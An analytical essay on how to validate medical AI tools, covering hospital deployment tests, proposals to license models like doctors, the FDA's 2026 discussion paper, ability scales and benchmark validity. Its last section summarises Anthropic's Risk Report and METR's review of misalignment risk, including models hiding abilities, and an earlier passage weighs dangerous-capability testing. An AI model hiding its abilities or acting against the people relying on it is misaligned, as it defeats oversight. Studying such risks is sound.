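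The hospital might allow new instructions or a new model version once the tool has passed the same criteria on a fixed set of past records. It would then run another round of planted errors and monitor the tool more closely for a month. Using the tool in children's wards, having it draft the medication section or dropping the doctor's signature would each change the intended use and require a new validation.

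### Which evidence carries over

Some evidence about the model can be reused for any deployment. The developer can report how much text the model can read at once, how easily someone could extract its training data, and how well it summarises long documents in general. If these results are poor, the hospital can reject the model without testing it on any letters.

Results from other hospitals are useful for planning but can't replace local tests. The most thorough of the Dutch tests, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the model and the doctors. But both reviewers trusted only 85.3% of the model's summaries, compared with 95.5% of the doctors', and both rejected nine of the model's and none of the doctors'.

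Mehri and colleagues turned off editing to measure the quality of the model's output alone. In the version now in routine use, doctors have to review and edit the drafts, so the study helps to estimate *d* but not *c*. The reviewers reported no invented statements, but without the full patient records they could hardly have spotted a plausible procedure that never took place.

So the new hospital can reuse the list of hazards, the test design and a rough idea of the error rate. It still needs its own sample of records, because its doctors may write notes differently, and its own evidence on how carefully they check.

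English health-service rules already split the work similarly. The maker must produce a hazard log and a clinical safety case, while the hospital must meet a separate standard for its own deployment, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. The hospital can ask for the maker's safety case, which includes any safeguards left to the hospital. Digital Health's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), an opinion piece, objects that these standards were made for predictable software and assume that testing reveals all the risks. That seems a reason to add monitoring and rules for changes rather than to abandon the split.

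In March 2026 the Royal College of GPs called for an independent evaluation of the London tool in varied settings, including high-pressure ones. At a meeting a month later, the London team reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no safety problems in its audits, but the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, questioned whether generic language models were suitable for this work. A good deployment study could answer most of that question. Nobody had yet shown that patients left hospital sooner, and a study would also have to show what patients gain, because they bear much of the risk of a tool that saves doctors time.

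### Reasoning backward from the model

The worked example began with a statement of purpose and derived everything else from it. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that this order fails for general-purpose models, even ones adapted for medicine. Under EU device rules, a maker states the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, estimates the hazards, reduces them and monitors the remaining risks. Each step depends on the one before, so a mistake about the purpose affects every later step.

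They imagine a tool that helps GPs decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. It accepts chest X-rays, patient notes and typed questions, and its maker has specified that it is for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. When a GP asks it to rule out a lung abscess, it answers, and in practice it has become a tool for lung disease in general. The maker did not choose this use, which came from a doctor's reasonable question and an ability the model already had.

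The later steps then go wrong too. The tool may invent symptoms of pneumonia, pleural infection or cancer, and the maker cannot reliably estimate how often each will happen because it cannot foresee the questions users will ask. If the maker rates the hazard by severity alone, it can assume the worst and find the tool unacceptable, or rank the hazard low and miss a real danger. Further training may remove obvious falsehoods but leave a fluent description of pneumonia that is correct in general and wrong about the patient. Monitoring is also difficult because it is unclear whether a good answer about an abscess is a malfunction. On this view, an intended-use statement can make a risk file look complete when the file omits some of the main hazards.

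Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers start with what the model can do in a type of task, such as answering questions, and identify the users, uses and hazards that would follow. The maker would then narrow the purpose to particular questions and situations, record which risks its safeguards can't remove, and watch for new uses after release. They intend this to complement the existing process, which would still end with an intended purpose.

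The objection is right about how to look for hazards. Someone who starts from the discharge tool's purpose will probably think of missing facts, while someone who starts from the model's abilities will notice that it can also interpret test results, and so might put a diagnosis in the letter that no doctor made. The exclusion of unrecorded diagnoses comes from the second approach, and a careful hospital would alternate between the two.

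It is less convincing as an objection to validating deployments. The lung-cancer tool drifts because doctors can type any question into it, whereas the discharge tool has no box for typing questions. Onitiu and colleagues also worry that a model will learn new uses after release, but Mökander and colleagues point out that once a developer has frozen a model, it does not update itself from new inputs. More often, people will discover new uses for abilities the model had from the start. A deployment with an open chat box does again have endless possible uses, and Freyer and colleagues expect validation to be harder for broad medical tools than for narrow ones. Validating deployments therefore works best where the maker can limit inputs and outputs, if those limits hold in practice.

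The backward method also needs information the device maker may not have. Onitiu and colleagues note that many openly available models would count as "software of unknown provenance", meaning third-party software that the device maker must analyse itself. They want developers of general-purpose models to supply better documentation, but then the deployment's safety case would again depend partly on evidence about the model.

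### Harms that belong to no deployment

A hospital could perfectly validate a tool that writes discharge letters while the same model, through another company's chatbot, helped someone make a weapon. A hospital's safety case would not cover that risk, and the tool's good performance would not reduce it. Validating deployments therefore leaves a serious gap if it is the only safeguard.

Habli and colleagues compare such abilities to a common cause failure, the engineering term for one fault that can affect many systems at once. They accept that developers should test for these abilities before release, and their template includes the results. But they add that even these tests rely on assumptions about the setting. A developer asking whether a model could significantly help a non-expert make a known biological weapon assumes a person with hostile aims, access to materials and some way of using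 the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor were more doubtful in 2024. They argued that the relevant information was already online, that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee it gave no help. Models have improved greatly since then, so the first two points need fresh evidence. Despite their doubts, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outside experts to probe models for early warning of new abilities attackers could gain. Cullen replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

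The best reply to the weapons objection is that the two kinds of testing have different purposes. A weapons test estimates the most that a determined person could get out of a model, and developers use the result to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The hospital needs to know how often doctors in routine work will sign a letter with a serious mistake in it, and a model that is no help to a terrorist could still leave a patient's antibiotics out of a letter.

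## The view that models should be examined and licensed like professionals

The imaginary hospital needed thousands of letters to validate a tool that drafts one part of one document. It wouldn't test a new doctor that way, even though discharge letters are only one of hundreds of things the doctor will do. It relies instead on the doctor's degree, national exams, years of supervised work and a licence that a medical board can take away. Several groups of doctors and policy researchers want to assess medical AI in much the same way, which regulators call competency assessment. In 2026 the FDA began to consider part of the idea.

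### Proposals to license medical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the FDA's device rules have mostly dealt with narrow, well-defined tasks and are harder to apply when one model works across many fields of medicine. Responsibility for such a product is also hard to assign, since one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third supply plug-ins.

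Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the stages of their scheme. A developer would first use "national board examinations" for AI to show that its model has certain predefined abilities. Accredited health systems would then try the model under supervision, as a kind of residency. The licence would list the functions the model may perform (such as interpreting images), the patients it may be used for and how independently it may act. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which of these functions to allow and could switch the model off. The model would take updated tests every year, and a licensing board could suspend or revoke its licence after complaints.

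This licence, with its list of functions, patients and degrees of independence, would be much narrower than a doctor's. A US medical licence is general, and the rules that keep an eye doctor from doing heart surgery come mostly from hospitals and specialty boards. The list is closer to the rules for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and it looks a lot like an intended-use statement.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, for AI that treats patients with little or no human supervision. Their motive is the shortage of doctors, since AI can only help existing clinicians treat more patients if a clinician has to check everything. Bergman described the scheme to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The model would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on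 all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a year or two with a defined scope in that clinic, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone.

Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal would move further from device rules by treating generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device", according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). They too want certification exams, expert supervision and periodic recertification, though they say the rules for physicians are no "literal blueprint". The certifier could be the FDA or a new national board with the power to withdraw certificates. Patel is a senior director at Google, which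 sells general-purpose models and so has an interest in how regulators treat them.

Some draft laws would make the AI itself a kind of healthcare provider. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US states, would create a new provider type for clinical AI and distinguish its services from commercial medical devices. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license AI by role (informational or autonomous) and sort conditions by risk, from preventive to critical. It also states that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human clinicians.

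In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called Bressman's version a "clever thought experiment" and raised two practical difficulties: deciding who answers for the model, and ensuring that regulators have enough expertise to examine it.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (18 August 2026) is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. It proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A client alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could take months or years.

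*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper cites two recent studies as concluding that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, lists three works behind the FDA's approach: Patel and Blumenthal's article, Bergman's, and a 2025 paper by Freyer and others in *Nature Medicine*. The first two fit the FDA's description best, because both base their proposed oversight on medical training and exams. Both are policy arguments, so the quoted phrase is a judgement about device rules rather than an experimental finding.

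The FDA's additional reason is that evaluators of older software test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

A chatbot is harder to validate than a device that reads mammograms because its maker may not know what people will ask, not because it has too many possible inputs. The number of possible mammograms is also astronomically large, and the rule of three gives the same bound whether a device could receive a million different inputs or a trillion.

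A representative sample can also miss rare emergencies. If one conversation in 5,000 involves a blood clot in the lung, a sample of 3,000 conversations is more likely than not to contain no such case. An exam can deliberately include 200 of them. This seems a better argument for exams than the number of inputs a model can receive.

### The risk grid

The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, and the FDA would ask for more evidence as it rises.

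In the paper's examples, as given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though both functions only provide information. Among devices that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

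A maker can't lower the ranking just by adding "talk to your doctor", because the FDA would judge how far an output actually tells the user what to do. It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. Patients may be less able than doctors to spot a wrong answer, so a function for patients may rank higher than the same function for professionals.

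The grid is sensible but far from a usable rule. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to the three existing risk classes for devices.

### Benchmarking

Evaluation before sale would have two parts, which the FDA calls benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means testing the device on large sets of cases without involving patients. The paper proposes ten elements, and makers would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

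| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Sending people for help in time, without false reassurance or sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying in scope | Resisting trick prompts, emotional pressure and drift in long chats, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | No false confidence where information is disputed or out of date |
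| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to one diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language and empathy, without pressure or encouragement to trust the device too much |
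| Generalizability | Reliability | Consistent answers over repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Carrying out tasks in several steps | Safe plans, noticing when a tool fails, and asking a person before doing anything irreversible |

The device maker would set its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. The graders should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer, and the FDA says this would apply even if the grader were a language model. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. But the FDA warns that the questions in public tests may have been in the model's training data, that the tests may be too easy to tell good models apart, or that the cases may not represent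 real patients.

### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not show how a device will perform in a clinic, so it describes five ways to confirm the results. They run roughly from the least to the most rigorous:

- In a retrospective evaluation, the device works through information from real patients that the maker already has.
- In a shadow deployment, it runs in a live clinic but its outputs do not affect anyone's care.
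- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, with or without knowing who produced it.
- In a prospective study, researchers follow new patients from the start, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The methods differ in what they measure as well as in cost. A shadow deployment of the discharge tool could show how often its drafts contain serious errors, but not how many of those errors doctors catch, because no doctor would be signing the drafts.

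For outputs with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the comparison might test the device alone or a clinician working with it, depending on the intended use.

### Where intended use comes back in

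The paper's approach resembles licensing but still relies on intended use. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, not the foundation model alone. A developer could give the agency a confidential file about its model, but the file would not authorise any medical use, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective for its users and purpose.

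So a company couldn't get one model "qualified in medicine" and then use it for any medical purpose. Even the element on staying in scope makes sense only if the maker has stated the scope. The main change from the discharge-tool example is that testers would sample abilities as well as cases, and could reuse some tests across many devices.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urges the FDA to test performance under defined conditions of use and to avoid broad claims of "competency", which could suggest human-like ability. It proposes testing tasks such as gathering patient information, identifying treatment options and recognising when a case needs escalation. These are close to several of the FDA's ten elements, so much of the disagreement is about what to call them. The Chamber's worry still seems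 fair, because a patient who hears that a chatbot has passed its medical exams may well assume that it can do whatever a doctor can.

An approved use of a language model can be narrow. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a tool from UpDoc, a conversational program built around a fixed protocol and supervised by clinicians. But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The discrepancy may come from different definitions of such a device.

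### What an exam score says about a model

A medical exam covers a tiny part of a doctor's work, but it is informative because the candidates have much else in common. They have been to medical school and examined patients under supervision. They have common sense, and they can lose their careers if they are careless. Hardly any candidate would describe a splint that nobody had applied, as one of the emergency-department drafts did, so no medical exam checks for it.

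A simple formula shows what goes missing when the candidate is a model. Let *x* be an exam score and *y* the quality of someone's work, each measured in standard deviations from the average of a group. If *r* is the correlation between them in that group, the best straight-line prediction is

*y* = *rx*

Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation *r* between exam scores and performance at work is 0.5 among doctors and 0.1 among models. A doctor who scores two standard deviations above the doctors' average on the exam would be expected to perform one standard deviation above average at work. A model that scores equally far above the models' average would be expected to perform only 0.2 standard deviations above the models' average at work, which may be higher or lower than the doctors' average. Researchers can't take *r* or the average from doctors and apply it to models. They have to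 measure both by comparing models' exam scores with their results in real use.

Bergman's threshold has this problem. A human candidate with a median score is probably about as good at the work as the median candidate, but a model with the same score could be much better or much worse. Digital Health Insights reports that an early version of ChatGPT passed the US licensing exam in 2023. The blood-pressure app that mistook a possible blood clot for jet lag ran on a later model, GPT-4. One bad answer is little evidence of how often the app fails, and the app's instructions may be as much at fault as the model. But the mistake illustrates why the FDA wants to test the finished device.

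Clinics that use the same model are also exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of not knowing about a dangerous drug interaction. About ten of them won't know about it, and their colleagues may notice. If 1,000 clinics instead rely on one model with a 1% chance of the same gap, there is a 1% chance that all of them will have the problem and a 99% chance that none will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but a widespread failure is far more likely with the model. Matching the median clinician may therefore be too low a bar for a very widely used model.

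In other ways a model is easier to examine than a person. Testers can give it 10,000 cases and then repeat them with the wording changed, which no doctor could sit through. They can also keep the version that passed. With so much direct testing, an examiner has less need to infer untested abilities from a few tested ones. The FDA's elements also go well beyond textbook knowledge, and the ones on reliability and uncertainty address weaknesses that human exams barely test.

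An exam is probably most useful for rejecting models. If a model gets contraindications wrong in an exam, there is no reason to try it on patients. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, and its strength depends on how closely the exam cases resemble the actual work.

Supervised practice provides better evidence because the patients are real. If reviewers found no serious errors in 1,000 cases, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors in similar cases below about 0.3%. This assumes that the reviewers would notice a serious error, which takes time. Chevon Rariy, who sits on an FDA advisory committee and welcomed Patel and Blumenthal's proposal, told Craven that it isn't realistic to ask overstretched clinicians to audit every output.

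The supervised period also makes the licensing proposals resemble validation of a deployment, since it tests a particular model on one clinic's patients. Bergman goes further and calls local validation "nonnegotiable" for health systems. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction tool, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients.

### Familiar testing under new names

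Adrienne Lenz, a device-regulation expert who writes for the FDA Law Blog, thinks the paper's two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, are mostly not new. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), she wrote that they "essentially describe verification and validation" and doubted whether the new terms would make things clearer.

Lenz seems right about confirmation. Benchmarking counts as verification only if the maker has written down what the device must achieve. Acceptance criteria should therefore come from the device's design requirements, and her more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how to write these for a product whose outputs vary and may keep changing. She thinks that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing.

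Comparing a model with a median clinician fills part of the gap by supplying a standard, but somebody first has to choose the task and the type of clinician. A median GP and a median cardiologist would set different standards for chest pain, and the FDA asks whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists.

Supporters don't necessarily mind that much of this is familiar. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the paper was a step in the right direction and openly acknowledged that generative AI is a "totally different beast". UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, also praised it, saying that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules, or bad actors and the reactions they provoke. These are good reasons for a common standard, but they don't show that it should be based on a medical exam.

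### Who could license a model

In the United States, states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. A machine that does a doctor's work doesn't fit clearly under either system. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion among regulators.

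The reformers disagree about who should oversee the models. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight whose certificates would bind the states. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal licensing board but say existing bodies could share the work, with the FDA assessing products before release and state medical boards handling discipline. The Cicero Institute's bill asserts the state's own authority over the practice of medicine.

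The FDA's approach probably needs less new law than these schemes, because the agency would still be approving devices for stated uses. Lenz thinks the FDA's suggestions for design and evaluation before sale fit existing processes, but some of its ideas about monitoring after sale may require new powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, treats the need for legislation as an open question.

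Liability is just as unsettled. A model has no career or savings to lose, so the threat of punishment has to fall on a person or company. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable where the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk, and the developer where the AI acts more independently. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This position serves the providers' interests, but a clinic usually can't see how a model was trained or change how it behaves.

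The FDA does not currently oversee general commercial chatbots, so neither an exam nor a liability rule for medical devices would apply to the one that the father asked about his daughter's fever. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers these chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

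## The view that a model can be tested without a stated use

Nobody has validated the father's chatbot for questions about fevers, but its developer can still test the model behind it. Some researchers think such tests are informative even without a stated use. One group thinks testers can measure a model's general abilities and then predict how well it will do at tasks nobody has tried. Another group focuses on dangerous abilities, and argues that if a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, no use of it can cause that harm.

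### From test scores to abilities

The proposals to license medical AI depend on how well a model's exam results predict its later work. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to make that kind of prediction for language models in general. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, has long argued for measuring the abilities of AI systems instead of their scores on particular tasks.

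An ordinary test score is a poor basis for prediction. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, but nobody can tell from that figure which questions the model will get right, even if one is obviously easy and another very hard. The score also depends on the test as much as on the model, since adding harder questions lowers it.

Zhou and colleagues' method has four steps:

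1. They wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands of whoever answers it, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for thinking skills such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.
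2. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on every scale. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with it.
3. They gave all the questions to 15 language models. For each level of each scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, and worked out what share the model answered correctly.
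4. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used to measure that ability. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions hundreds of times, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because repeating questions doesn't change the success rate at any level of difficulty.

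### A worked prediction

Let *d* be the demand of a question, *a* the model's ability on the same scale and *k* the steepness of the curve. The usual S-shaped curve gives the chance of a correct answer as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

When the demand equals the ability, *p* is one half.

Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. Using invented numbers, the question rates 3 for knowledge of applied science, which includes medicine, 4 for quantitative reasoning and less than 3 for everything else. The model's ability is 4.5 in applied science and 3 in quantitative reasoning, and *k* is 1. Quantitative reasoning is the highest demand, so its curve applies, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%.

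If ordinary software does the arithmetic, the quantitative demand falls to 1. Knowledge is then the highest demand, and the chance of success rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. An evaluator can therefore use the two profiles to predict the likely failure, explain it, and see what might fix it.

This calculation uses one demand at a time. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each language model. The program takes all 19 numbers for a question and estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly.

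If this method works, it weakens the argument that nobody can say anything about a general-purpose model before choosing a use. That argument depends on the fact that R(u), the model's failure rate in use u, varies between uses. A hospital could rate a few hundred of its own questions and estimate R(u) from tests that someone else ran on the model for no particular use. The use still matters because the hospital has to supply the questions, but this step comes at the end and takes much less work.

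### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues scored their predictions with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

They tested the predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks that they had left out of its training. They also compared it with a fine-tuned language model and a simpler program based on word meanings, both of which worked from the text of the questions. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

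| What was new | Predictor using the ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Predictor using word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings help most with the least familiar questions, which are the ones that matter for an untested use. Even then, the predictor puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. Its score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

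Zhou and colleagues think more varied questions would close much of the gap. They also had too few hard questions, as shown by o1 getting 84% of the whole set right. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales need to go higher. Zhou and colleagues suggested adding a second set of ratings for questions at level 5 and above.

A hospital that wants to know its overall failure rate needs accurate percentages more than a correct ranking of questions. Predicted and actual success rates differed by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and about 4 points for new benchmarks. That is accurate enough to reject a poor model or choose between two very different ones, but too coarse for the imaginary discharge tool, whose rate of serious omissions had to stay within 1 percentage point of the doctors' own.

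The scales are also coarse because medicine, law, business, agriculture and engineering all share the one for applied science, so a model could get a high rating there and still know little about drug doses for children. The test questions had answers that a grader could mark right or wrong, which is hard to do for a discharge letter. The models also answered without human users, so trials with users are still needed to find out what happens when a person asks the questions and acts on the answers.

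David Dalrymple and colleagues argued more generally in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing assumes the inputs in deployment will resemble those in the test. Rating what questions demand relaxes this assumption somewhat, because a new question has to resemble the old ones only in its demands, not in its wording or subject. But someone still has to show that the scales include whatever makes the new questions hard for the model, and models sometimes fail at things people find easy.

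Follow-up work has so far aimed more at making it cheaper to measure each new model. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions. For a hospital, it would be more useful to predict a model's results on a sample of the hospital's real work, then run the model and see how far off the prediction was.

### What the benchmarks measure

Ability scores also depend on the quality of the test questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, or whether they measure the abilities they are said to measure. They used keyword searches, AI screening and manual checks to narrow 46,114 articles from leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024, to 445 that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those 445 articles.

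Almost every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a real difference from luck.

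The AIME shows how this can mislead. Students sit it without calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models struggle with. Models may have improved at this since, but the AIME's sample of problems has the same gap whichever model is tested.

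Two reviewers fully assessed only 46 of the articles in the review, and their agreement on those was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts good and bad practices in test design but doesn't measure how wrong the scores are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is part of an effort to measure that error.

Zhou and colleagues found similar faults using a different method. A civil-service exam that supposedly measured logical reasoning also made heavy demands on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue for rating each question and regrouping the questions by what they demand, instead of relying on the benchmark's name.

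One of Bean and colleagues' recommendations is harder to follow without a stated use. They advise designers to define the whole range of possible tasks and draw a representative sample from it. For discharge letters, the range is obvious because the hospital can take next month's discharges. No such list exists for "reasoning" or "knowledge of applied science", so the test's designers have to decide which questions to include and how many of each. That decision is a lot like choosing a mix of uses.

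### Ruling out a harm in every use

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can be tested without knowing what the model will be used for or how common each use is, because the claim isn't about an average across uses.

Evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities puts a limit on the worst that can happen, but it doesn't show that the model is fit for anything. A program that answered every question with "no" would pass every test for dangerous abilities but would be useless for writing discharge letters. Passing also doesn't rule out harms that need only ordinary abilities, such as a phishing email or an omission from a patient's summary.

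Showing that a model has an ability is also much easier than showing that it lacks one. One success is enough to prove the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt, gave the model too little time or withheld a tool it needed. Testers who want to rule out an ability therefore have to try hard to get the model's best performance, for example by having specialists write the prompts or by giving the model extra training.

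The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who stops after 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no working answer, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. The attacker also has to recognise which answer works. This is easy when breaking into a computer but much harder in chemistry, where checking an answer may take a laboratory.

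A claim about "every use" still depends on the assumptions that Habli and colleagues pointed out, about who is using the model and with what resources. A model that can't help a novice might help a trained chemist, or might help the novice once someone connects it to specialist software. The claim holds for every use by people with no more skill, money or equipment than the testers assumed. That is narrower than it first appears, but it still covers far more than a validation of one deployment.

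### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives this kind of testing a legal basis. Its rules for high-risk systems depend largely on a system's intended purpose, but its duties for general-purpose models apply whatever the model is for. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the basic duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Every company that provides a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

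Companies have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health and security. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of how the model will be used.

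The company must notify the Commission about such a model and evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, and record and report serious incidents, as RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out. Companies that follow neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

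Keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily avoid these duties. A company that builds its own model into a product is normally treated as having put the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that serve purely internal processes, but the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

These rules still require some thought about use, because a company can't assess a foreseeable effect on public health without imagining how people will use the model. But the company doesn't have to choose one use and show that the model is good at it. The rules also don't specify how much systemic risk is acceptable, so a company's assessment has no fixed acceptance criterion like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

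### An argument from limited ability in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes assessments of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, which here means the danger that a model might act against the interests of the people relying on it. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment.

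METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

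The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their agreement is still an expert judgement about what the models couldn't do, which is much weaker than a measured limit on the risk.

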